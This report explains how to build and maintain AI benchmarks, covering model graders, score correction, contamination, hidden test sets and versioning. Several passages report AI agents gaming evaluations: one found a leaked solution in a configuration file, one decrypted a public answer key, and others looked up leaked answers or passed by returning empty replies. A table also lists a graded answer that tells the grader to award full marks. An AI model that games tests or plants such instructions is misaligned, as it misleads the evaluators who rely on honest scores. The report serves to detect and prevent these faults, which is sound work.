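A builder can give a model grader the whole rubric at once or have it judge each criterion separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods with five models. Experts had already scored the answers, which came from four benchmarks covering school essays, biology questions, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests.

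The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt. In the others, a model rewrote the rubric, the grader checked a list of items one at a time, a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, or software optimised the prompt using artificial examples. The team measured the average difference between the grader's and the experts' scores, as a share of the scale.

This error ranged from 4% to 26% across models and benchmarks when the whole rubric was in one prompt. GPT-4.1's error was 4% on the DNA orders, 10% on the harmful requests, 12% on biology and 13% on essays. The study's headline result is a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker model graders, including one specially trained for grading. GPT-4.1 also did at least as well as nonexperts, at less than a thousandth of the cost, but this comparison is only a pilot because it used three nonexperts per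 benchmark.

In the RAND study, splitting the rubric into smaller criteria raised GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests from 10% to 24%. This result may not apply to HealthBench, which also grades each criterion separately, because HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria for particular conversations. In the RAND study, a model derived the criteria from a general rubric, and software set their weights using artificial answers. The biology test is a closer comparison because experts had listed what each answer should contain. Checking those items one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12% to 14%, a difference that could be due to chance.

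Other evidence favours more structure. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a test of personal health assistants, a grader agreed more closely with six experts when it used a structured rubric (kappa of 0.79) than when it used a set of general principles (0.43). Because the models in the RAND study are now old, a builder should try both methods on a sample of the benchmark's own answers.

### How to test a grader

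The first test compares the grader with experts on ordinary answers from every stratum. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a good design for this. It took three random items from each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all, and three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics judged the answers independently. Each physician was compared with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements between those two, which gave a fairer estimate of how well a human grader does.

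The model grader passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample has a wider interval, which makes passing easier. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A sample for a public benchmark should include answers from several developers' models, both good and bad.

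Ordinary answers may not reveal a grader's rare faults, so the builder should also write answers designed to expose them. These tests work whether the grader is a program or a model.

| Test answer | Right verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer with one planted error, such as a reversed conclusion | Fail that criterion | Rewards fluent writing |
| A correct answer in unusual wording or an equivalent form | Pass | Compares words instead of meaning |
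| An empty reply | Fail | Treats doing nothing as success |
| "It depends on many factors" | Fail | Rewards vagueness |
| A list of every possible answer | Fail | Looks only for the right answer |
| A justified statement that data are missing | Pass | Accepts only what is in the key |
| A wrong answer that tells the grader to give full marks | Fail | Obeys the text it is grading |

A grader should be tested with empty replies, because even well-known benchmarks have given credit for them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined tau-bench, in which AI agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On these, the benchmark counted an agent as successful if it left the records unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses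 therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%. An inactive agent could pass 6% of the retail tasks.

Model graders can make the same mistake. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the model grader accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". A life cycle item labelled "not settled" would have this fault if its grader counted an empty reply as a cautious answer. Builders should test the whole benchmark with a program that always returns an empty reply, and publish the program's score.

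Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. For model graders, it requires evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and a design that resists manipulation. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven used flawed methods to determine whether an agent had succeeded.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

The expert-graded sample gives two error measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If t is the true share of acceptable answers, the observed pass rate is:

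observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first term covers acceptable answers that pass, and the second covers unacceptable answers that pass by mistake. Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 and passes 65% of the answers, the true pass rate is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a rubric with points, the builder can correct the pass rate for each criterion before applying the weights.

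The correction makes the result less precise. If the 65% comes from 200 independent answers, its margin of error is about seven points. If the builder estimated sensitivity from 100 acceptable answers and specificity from 50 unacceptable ones, the corrected 60% has a margin of about 11 points. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the grader is barely better than chance and its scores can't be usefully corrected.

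The formula also assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every model. In Omni-MATH-2, Omni-Judge gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost the same score, 83.5% and 83.4%, but the better grader put them 5.4 points apart. Correcting Omni-Judge's scores with a single sensitivity and specificity would leave them almost equal. Correction can also enlarge a false gap between models. With the numbers in the example above, dividing by 0.75 turns a gap of six points into one of eight.

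The builder therefore has to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and for each stratum if error rates also differ between strata. Each new model requires a new expert-graded sample. If that is too expensive, the benchmark can publish the uncorrected score with the grader's known error rates and warn readers not to rely on small differences between scores.

### Program, model or person?

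A program should check any property that a written rule can settle for every answer, such as whether allocation shares add up to 100%. A model grader is suitable for criteria that require reading the answer, provided that experts mostly agree on them and the grader has matched the experts on that type of criterion. In the paint item, it could decide whether the answer mentions the paint's lifetime. People should judge everything else, including criteria on which the model grader failed its tests and criteria where a single wrong pass could do serious harm.

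Splitting a criterion into parts often leaves less for people to grade. For example, if a model grader checks whether the answer reports the reversal, the expert only has to judge whether the advice to the company is sound.

Experts should also check some of the model grader's verdicts whenever the benchmark tests a new model. Ballon and colleagues recommend using several graders on contested items, and experts can start with the answers on which two graders disagree. As with golden labels, they also need to check a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree.

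## How much of the benchmark can be made public?

Outsiders can check a benchmark's answers and graders only if they can see them. But developers and AI agents that search the web can also see whatever is public. Some parts are riskier to publish than others, so a builder can decide on each one separately.

| Part | What readers gain | What the test risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | They can judge whether the tasks resemble real work, and run the test themselves | Developers can train models on the questions, even without the answers |
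| Golden labels | They can find and correct wrong answers | A model can memorise the answers or look them up |
| Rubrics | They can dispute the criteria and weights | A model can learn to mention whatever earns points |
| Checker code | They can find scoring faults and regrade stored answers | Developers can exploit a fault before anyone fixes it |
| Raw answers | They can recheck scores and study how models fail | Answers often repeat the prompt, and a strong model's answers are nearly an answer key |
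| Review records | They can see why experts chose a label and how far they agreed | The experts' reasons give away the answer |

Checker code is usually the safest part to publish, as long as the labels are in a separate file. Publishing a model's raw answers is riskier than it looks, because if the model gets 90% of the hidden items right, its answers reveal 90% of the labels.

### How contamination happens

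The best-known way for models to see benchmark questions before they are tested is through training data. Developers train models on text from the web, where people copy benchmark questions into forums, papers and exam guides. Many questions are online before the benchmark exists. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

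Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on it. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 public items, and each version would score 50% in the long run. The standard error is five points, so if the results were independent, the best version would score about 59% by luck. Versions of one model tend to miss the same items, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows with every round of testing.

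Agents add a third route, because they can find the answer during the test, even if the items are newer than the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this on six medical benchmarks, mostly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect. They looked for search results that pointed to the benchmark or to exam sites, pages that contained the question or its source text, and pages that contained both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to 24% of the questions. On the other five benchmarks, the share was between 1% and 8%.

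Only pages that contained the answer reliably helped the agent. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time when it found such a page and 79% of the time one step later, counting steps without an answer as wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect on total scores at up to four points for 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That looks too high, since they detected a leaked answer for only three of those questions, which could add at most two points.

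Leaked answers can be a serious problem even when web search barely changes the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The difference may be small because the model had already seen many of these questions in training.

Agents can sometimes find an answer without the web. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI also searched its old test logs for cheating and confirmed only a few cases in which looking up a solution had worked, though its search tool may have missed others.

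### Defences and their limits

A *canary string* is a long random code that the builder puts in every benchmark file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has probably trained on a document that included it. But the canary only works if developers look for it, and anyone who copies a question into a forum will probably leave it out, so a model that can't complete the code may still have seen the questions.

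*Held-out items*, which the builder keeps private, give better protection, but readers have to trust that the builder didn't change them after seeing the scores. The builder can remove this worry by publishing a *hash* of the hidden file before testing starts. A hash is a short code that a standard function, such as SHA-256, calculates from the file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. When the items are released, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the items haven't changed.

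If each item has its own hash, the builder can reveal one item without revealing the rest. The builder needs to add random text to each item before hashing it, or an outsider could hash all four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one matches. A hash doesn't prove that the labels are right or that nobody leaked the file.

Encrypting a public answer key isn't enough to protect it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a public web-search test and decrypted its answers.

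Replacing items regularly limits the damage from any leak. It mostly requires expert time. By the earlier estimate of 125 hours to review 200 items, replacing a quarter of them each year would take about 31 hours of review, plus the time to write the new items. This is somewhat easier in life cycle assessment because new emission factors come out every year, and a builder can turn them into items before they reach most models' training data.

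Wang and colleagues recommend having all agents search the same closed collection of documents. The builder has to choose it with the benchmark's sources in mind, because it may contain the answers. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. With a closed collection, the builder also can't test whether an agent finds good sources on the open web, which is part of the job in life cycle assessment. If the test needs the open web, the builder can at least keep the search logs. CAISI suggests reviewing them for cheating, stating clear rules in the prompt and standardising what agents may do.

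If the logs show a leak, rerunning the item is better than marking the answer wrong. Anthropic did both when it corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. For a single agent, it marked three leaked answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaking pages and reran 11 problems, and the agents still got eight right.

### Testing on a server that keeps the data

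A builder can run a downloadable model on its own computers without showing anyone the items. Commercial models normally run on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every prompt. Contracts can forbid the developer to store the prompts, but the builder can't easily verify that the developer complies.

Alternatively, a neutral organisation can hold the data. NIST (2026) set out such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in a road map dated 24 July. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and model providers submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. It keeps the data private so that nobody can train on them, and so that owners can contribute data they don't want to publish.

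The programme is still small. It started with three tests and the results of one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the tests as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST's *FAQs*, users shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

A server can also leak labels through its scores. A developer with unlimited submissions can change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up. The server should therefore limit submissions and report rounded scores.

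NIST's design requires developers to hand over their models or provide access to them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot in which neither the developer nor the evaluator has to reveal its secrets. The model processes the prompts in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents private even from the computer's operator. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used unreleased prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

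An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, so the new pilot is much stronger evidence that the method works. But keeping the test material private makes errors harder to find, because a developer that can't see the prompts or its own model's responses can't point out a wrong golden label.

### Comparing public and held-out scores

If a model does much better on public items than on held-out ones, contamination is one explanation. The public items may also be easier, because builders often choose clear, simple examples to publish.

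Wang and colleagues compared groups of questions assuming the groups were equally hard, and their results show how this can mislead. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90% on questions where its searches turned up no suspicious sites and 86% where they did. The agent probably searched longer on hard questions and so came across more of these sites. The leaks themselves are unlikely to have lowered its score.

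The best solution is to split the items at random within each stratum before publishing any, so that the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. If the split wasn't random, the builder can estimate the difference in difficulty with an older model, trained before the public items appeared. In this invented example, each set has 100 items.

| Model | Public | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
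| Older model, trained before publication | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| Newer model | 88% | 72% | 16 points |

Contamination can't explain the older model's gap, so the public items are probably easier, by about six points. The rest of the newer model's gap is:

excess gap = (P_new − H_new) − (P_old − H_old) = 16 − 6 = 10 points

P is a model's score on the public items and H is its score on the held-out ones. If the four scores are independent, the margin on the excess gap is about 17 points, so even this result could be due to chance. About 300 items in each set would reduce the margin to 10 points. Both models answer the same items, which usually narrows the margin somewhat. The newer model may also have improved more on easy items than on hard ones, so it's better to use several older models.

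When labels are calculated, a builder can change the numbers in a question instead. If a model answers the public question about 250 kWh correctly but fails the same question with 270 kWh, it may have memorised the answer. This comparison keeps the difficulty almost constant and needs no secret items.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the public items are clean. The held-out items may have leaked too, or the model may score so high on both sets that there is no room for a difference.

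### Secrecy or openness?

NIST's reasons for secrecy are strong when people use the scores to make decisions. A buyer wants to know how a model will do on work it hasn't seen, and a test the model may have memorised can't measure that.

Advocates of openness reply that outsiders can't correct an answer key they can't see. Philippov and colleagues built their dictionary benchmark on a test set from 2017, which they and one other team could later correct only because its key was public. Xiao and Cai needed public code and data to find LegalBench's deleted decimal points, whereas outsiders couldn't find the errors in FrontierMath's unpublished problems. Secrecy also gives the builder more power, because readers can't tell whether the items favour a sponsor's product.

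However, publishing an answer key doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. MMLU's was public for years before Gema and colleagues reviewed it. By the time outsiders have corrected a key, the items may already be in the training data of the models the benchmark is supposed to test. A secret benchmark is therefore better for measuring new models, even though faults are easier to find in an open one.

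Most builders can get some of the benefits of both publishing and withholding items by releasing a sample and hiding the rest. AusClinBench, a clinical benchmark, has 30 public items and 112 held-out ones. For a life cycle suite of 200 items, a builder could publish all the checker code and 50 items with their labels, rubrics, review records and model answers. The other 150 items would produce the main score, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

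Auditors could check a random sample of the hidden items and publish the number of errors in each stratum. They should have no ties to the builder or to any developer whose model is being tested. When the builder retires a hidden item, it should publish the item's whole record so that outsiders can judge what the hidden part of the benchmark was like.

Outsiders can also work with hidden data without seeing it. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, participants get a public training set and submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. A server runs the code on recorded answers that the organisers have never released. A benchmark could similarly let outsiders submit an improved checker and see how it changes the scores.

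### Legal limits

In expert fields, copyright and licences may limit how much of a benchmark the builder can publish. For example, practitioners in life cycle assessment rely on ISO standards, which are under copyright, and on commercial databases whose licences usually forbid customers to republish the data. The builder can write items that cite the edition and clause of a standard without copying its text. For a database, the item can give the name and version of the entry, and users with their own licence can look up the value. People without a licence can't rerun those items, so it's worth using open sources, such as the UK government's conversion factors, wherever they can replace the commercial data.

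Removing names from patient or client data may not be enough to make it safe to publish, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify a patient. A factory's energy use can identify the company if no other company makes the same product, and may reveal its costs to competitors. The builder can change the details or invent a similar case, though invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones. Even if the builder never publishes the real records, sending them to a commercial model discloses them to its developer, which the patient or client may not have allowed.

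A sequestered server or an enclave can make such data usable. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop tests for cases where intellectual property, data protection or national security requires secrecy. NIST promises to protect submissions as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive government material. But its road map lists adequate security for such operational data as an aim for the finished programme, so a hospital should ask what protection is in place now before it submits any records.

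## How should changes to a benchmark be versioned?

Once outsiders can see part of a benchmark, they will find mistakes in it, and every correction changes the test. A score therefore means little without a version number. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an established test of AI agents that operate a desktop computer, but completes only 20.6% of the tasks in its successor, OSWorld 2.0. The makers deliberately rebuilt that test with much longer tasks. Small corrections can also change scores, and readers are less likely to notice them.

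### Releases and manifests

A *manifest* is a file that lists the exact version of every component in a release. It has to cover everything that can change a score.

| Component | Example of a change that moves scores | What the manifest records |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The builder drops some hard items | Hash of the item file |
| Golden labels | A correct answer no longer counts as wrong | Hash of the answer key |
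| Rubrics | A criterion gets more points | Hash of the rubric file |
| Checkers | The program learns to read decimals | Code version |
| Model grader | A newer model marks more strictly | Model identifier, settings and grading prompt |
| Prompts | An instruction becomes clearer | Hash of the prompt file |
| Running code | Agents get more steps | Code version and step limit |
| Environment | A database or website is updated | Software and database versions, network access |

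The manifest for OSWorld 2.0 lists the versions of the task dataset, the main code and the code for the benchmark's websites, which are copies of services such as Gmail and Slack. The team hosts these copies itself so that they don't change without warning. The manifest also contains hashes of the tasks and defines the system image (a snapshot of the operating system and its software) for each hosting provider.

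The team never edits a published release. To correct a task, they create new versions and a new manifest. The paper's results come from release v2026.06.24. Each run stores its release, component versions, provider, image and whether the set-up was verified, which separates official results from a developer's local tests. Yuan and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one release.

Hashes can catch mistakes that version numbers miss, because people sometimes forget to change a number. In *EnvOS* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, the stored hashes showed that four runs had used an earlier version of the running code than the manifest listed. Another file had gone missing, and its hash confirmed that a backup copy was the right one. *Relic* (2026), which tests teams of AI agents, calculates an identifier from the scoring code, so any edit to the code produces a new identifier,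 and old results keep their original one.

The environment is the easiest component to overlook. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and found that five reference solutions failed when an option turned off network access. The system images had not changed, but nobody had recorded which version of the Go programming tools they contained. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on Microsoft's Business Central software, ties each task to a numbered release of the software because temporary builds soon disappear. A life cycle suite should likewise tie each task to a numbered release of its databases.

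Readers also need a *changelog*, a dated list of what changed and why. For example, Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) for a coding benchmark records both new models and a switch to a different testing framework on 8 July. Adding a model doesn't affect the other scores, but switching frameworks might, so the entry for a switch should state whether the older models were run again. The most useful entries list the affected items, the old and new labels, the evidence for the change and its effect on each model's score.

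*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) recommends showing the version next to the benchmark's name everywhere and giving each version its own DOI. It also suggests assuming that any model tested before a new version came out was tested on the old one. That is a reasonable guess about old reports, but a model tested after the release may not have been tested on the new version, because people can keep using an old copy for months.

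### Rescore or rerun?

Xiao and Cai point out that if the source text, question and case stay the same, a corrected label or checker can be applied to the stored answers. This is *rescoring*. If the correction restores missing source text or changes the decision the model has to make, the stored answers are to a different question, and the models need a *rerun*. Fixing RuleArena's airline questions, which don't specify which bags get the free allowance, would require a rerun. Asking for the lowest total cost would remove the ambiguity but create a new task.

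| Change | What to do with existing scores |
|---|---|
| Corrected label or accepted range | Rescore stored answers |
| Corrected checker | Rescore stored answers |
| Changed rubric | Regrade stored answers on the changed criteria |
| New model grader | Have the old and new graders mark the same answers |
| Changed prompt, restored source text or new decision problem | Rerun the affected items |
| New running code, tools or environment | Rerun, unless the change can't affect answers |
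| Removed item | Recalculate scores and report the old and new number of items |
| Added item | Run every model on it |
| New model in the results table | Nothing |

A simple numbering rule would be to go from 1.0 to 1.1 if a change only requires rescoring existing answers, and to 2.0 if it requires rerunning the models. Rescoring is only possible if the builder kept the raw answers.

If a corrected label also appears in another item's prompt, models need to be rerun on that item, because rescoring their old answers can't show how they would respond to the new prompt. OpenExempt, a benchmark about which property people can protect from creditors, gives models the reference answers to earlier steps. Xiao and Cai recalculated the amounts in those answers for 69 cases and gave three models a simplified final question. With the revised amounts in place of the originals, Haiku 5.5's accepted answers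 rose from 50 to 68, while Gemma 4 31B's fell from 65 to 64. All three models answered all 69 cases correctly when the prompt left out the amounts.

Replacing the model grader can change which model ranks first, as it did in Omni-MATH-2. If a builder changes the grader when new models arrive, nobody can tell how much of a higher score comes from the models rather than the new grader. The builder should therefore run both graders on the same stored answers from every model and publish the difference in scores for each model and stratum. A random sample of answers is enough if regrading all of them costs too much.

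When a prompt and its answer key disagree, the builder can often choose which to change. For example, a life cycle assessment item might ask for a product's emissions without naming an allocation method, while the key assumes allocation by mass. The builder could accept answers from other valid methods, which needs only rescoring, or add "by mass" to the prompt, which needs a rerun. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the coding benchmark, recommends correcting the instructions and leaving the tests alone, because a weaker test measures something else. It also recommends having a solution written from the new instructions alone, to check that they are sufficient. This advice suits code, where the tests usually record what the software's owners wanted, but in life cycle assessment the mistake may be a key that allows only one method.

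Two checks can catch a faulty rescore. First, the builder can rescore the stored answers with the old key and confirm that the results match the old scores exactly. Second, the builder can check that no score moved by more than the share of labels corrected. In an unweighted total, a larger move means that something else changed. Xiao and Cai's correction changed 9% of RuleArena's tax labels, and the three models gained 5.0, 6.7 and 8.3 points, all within the 9-point limit.

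### How far a correction can move a score

WorkBench is a set of 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected the 2024 version and tested GPT-4 on both versions in the same way. The same model scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected version.

Some corrections affected only the scoring. An error in counting days had given a few tasks the wrong answer, and the scorer had rejected correct charts whose file names ended with a different date. Other corrections changed what the agent saw or could do. Some prompts had asked about "more than" when the answer key was calculated for "less than", and one search tool had returned at most five results, so an agent couldn't find out who had the most tasks. By Xiao and Cai's distinction, the scoring corrections would need only a rescore, while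 the others would need a rerun. The wording or correct answer changed for 56 tasks (8%), or about 90 to 95 tasks including changes to what counts as a pass.

The paper's headline comparison is between GPT-4's 43% in 2024 and Claude Fable 5's 98% in June 2026, a difference of 55 points. The difference falls to 41 points when GPT-4 is scored on the corrected benchmark. Eight of the other 14 points come from the corrections. The remaining six may come from changes in how the agent was run, since the 2024 code had to extract commands from free text and sometimes failed. Even 41 points may overstate the improvement, because WorkBench has been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on it.

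Correcting a benchmark tends to change its scores more than its rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes the repair of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The ranking of agents changed little in version 2.1, but individual scores moved noticeably. A buyer choosing between two models may therefore be able to use an old ranking, but a buyer who requires a minimum score needs to know which version a model's score came from.

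### Errors that leave no trace

In the cases above, the people making the changes knew about them. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, looked for errors nobody had noticed. Liu recalculated results from the published logs of two leaderboards without running any agents. These were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models on several benchmarks, and the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service benchmark tau-bench.

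HAL had tested nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks with two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model act as an agent. One, Tool-Calling, was written for the benchmark, and the other, Generalist, was meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 30%, 13 points below Tool-Calling. A reader might conclude that a general-purpose agent is much worse at specialised work.

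The gap came from the grading. Tau-bench grades a conversation only after it formally ends, and Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes (attempts at a task) but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded episodes by the benchmark's rule, Generalist's score rose to 43% and the gap closed.

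Most of that gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged, the same weak rule that lets an agent pass some tau-bench tasks with empty replies. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%, though according to the logs those extra passes were real successes, with the agent making the required change each time. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and there is too little data to tell whether those smaller gaps are real. The original claim of a large penalty for generality is no longer supported, but the two scaffolds haven't been shown to be equally good with every model.

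Liu found two other errors in HAL's records:

- The cost column counted some model calls twice. Costs were exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, the error also distorted comparisons of value for money.
- The logs mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. To work out the right final state, the grader carries out the reference solution, and 68% of 2,334 airline records listed those steps as the agent's own. In 58 records the agent had used no tools at all, yet the log displayed the complete reference solution.

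The fourth problem concerned rescoring. τ²-bench has a command that grades old logs with new code, and Liu tested it on three groups of tasks. For banking tasks, the maintainers had announced a correction and warned that scores before and after it weren't comparable. The correction reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. For airline tasks, the changelog listed the corrections without such a warning. These corrections changed the verdict on 77 of 800 attempts, moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points, and swapped the ranks of two models.

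The telecom scores were wrong because the command identified one type of test by the agent's name, and four files used a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the test without some of the tools the agent had used. The command gave warnings about individual calls but no error, and it printed scores 59 to 82 points too low. Either of the two checks on rescoring described earlier would probably have revealed the problem, because a modest list of corrections could not explain such a large drop.

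Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October the maintainers had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. The notices warn that some costs are overstated, describe Generalist's scores as a lower bound and tell users to remove the reference actions from the logs. The maintainers left the published numbers and archives unchanged, so anyone who had already downloaded the logs wouldn't see the warnings. As of 3 November, the maintainers of tau-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to the reports about their code, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

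The audit also had to be corrected. Its first version checked only the end of each log for the grader's actions, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes that had been graded.

Liu proposes five inexpensive checks:

| Check | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Publish the share of attempts that the grader marked | Generalist's 51% |
| Count each model call once, and compare that total with the sum of all logged calls | Costs exactly twice too high |
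| Label each logged action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's | Reference actions in the agent's log |
| Name the grading version, publish before-and-after results for each task, and stop if too many replayed actions fail | The telecom collapse and the airline changes |
| Put a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset | Faults in files that people have already downloaded |

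These four cases come from only two leaderboards, so they don't show how common such errors are. A benchmark that compares one answer with one label has fewer places where such errors can go unnoticed, as Liu acknowledges. But a life cycle checker could easily crash on an unusual unit and record a zero. The first check in the table would catch that, as long as the program counts a crash separately from a wrong answer.

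### Who looks after it?

Someone has to find and correct these faults. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, on a scale from 0 to 15. The average scores were 10.7 for design, 9.7 for maintenance and 6.1 for implementation. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had one for only some of the results. The criteria for maintenance were modest: someone had checked in the past year that the code worked, users could report problems, and the benchmark had a named contact person.

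*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, finds that maintenance is uneven and argues that it should count as part of a benchmark's quality. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, has fields for the maintainer, how to report errors, the changelog policy and the events that should prompt a review.

An error report is most useful if it gives the release, the item, the disputed label or verdict, and a source for the correction. Terminal-Bench's maintainers combine such reports with public logs of agents' attempts. AI agents sort the suspected faults, and people decide what to change. Examining strong agents' failures can also reveal faults that reading the files misses, because some tests turn out to be wrong only when they reject a good solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used this method to flag 39 tasks that had passed an earlier review of the materials.

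If agents propose many of the corrections, the answer key may drift towards the agents' own answers. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking facts in research reports, guards against this with a small hidden set of trusted labels and a new round of human review once agents have changed about 5% of the verdicts.

A benchmark can develop faults without anyone editing it, because the sources or software it depends on change. *BC-Bench* reruns its tasks every week to make sure they still work. A life cycle suite could also run its code weekly, but a person needs to check its sources only about once a year, after the new emission factors come out. That is a good time to look for official corrections to older editions, check that links work and review the items labelled "not settled".

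It's better to add a confirmed error to the public list of known errors straight away but save the correction for a scheduled release, perhaps twice a year. Releasing each correction as soon as it's ready would scatter scores across many versions. A fault that affects many items justifies an earlier release, as with FrontierMath's second version. The old release should stay available. According to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, SWE-Bench Pro still provides its original grading code and system images so that people can reproduce the old numbers.

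### When to retire a benchmark

Even a well-kept benchmark eventually stops being useful for its original purpose. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) observe in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that benchmarks lose their ability to tell models apart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, lasted longer than most but is now clearly saturated. Besides saturation, the reasons San Joaquin and colleagues give for retiring a benchmark include leaked answers, too many wrong labels and a task that no longer matters. They set no numerical thresholds, and they let a builder retire just part of a benchmark, for example by replacing a stratum affected by leaked answers and keeping the rest.

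A benchmark can still be useful when the strongest systems score close to 100%. These systems fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so small differences between them mean nothing. But scores for smaller and cheaper systems still range from 87.2% to 97.5% on the full set, and from 52.9% to 88.2% on its hard tasks. Developers can also use such a benchmark to check that an update hasn't broken anything, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves needs explaining. Likewise, maintainers could stop using a saturated life cycle suite to rank the leading models, while firms keep using it to check whether a cheap model is good enough.

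When a builder retires a benchmark, San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a public report that covers the reasons, the affected versions, how to interpret past scores, and any replacement. They also recommend posting the report wherever the benchmark was published and archiving the data and code, with a contact person listed. They advise planning all this when the benchmark is built, since its builders may later move on to other work.

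Builders may also be reluctant to retire a benchmark that made their reputation, and AI companies have little reason to drop one their models do well on. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want to let government agencies and industry panels list a benchmark as retired without its builders' consent, with a process for builders to appeal. In life cycle assessment, a professional association could keep such a list.

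## How can a new model be compared with an earlier one?

Freezing a release keeps the items, the answer key and the code the same, but the models can still change. Suppose a model scores 74% on release 1.0 in March and 78% in September, under the same name. Some names always point to the latest version, so the developer may have replaced the model. Or the developer may have changed a default setting, such as the *reasoning effort*, which determines how much a model works through a problem before it answers. If the model can search the web, it will also find different pages.

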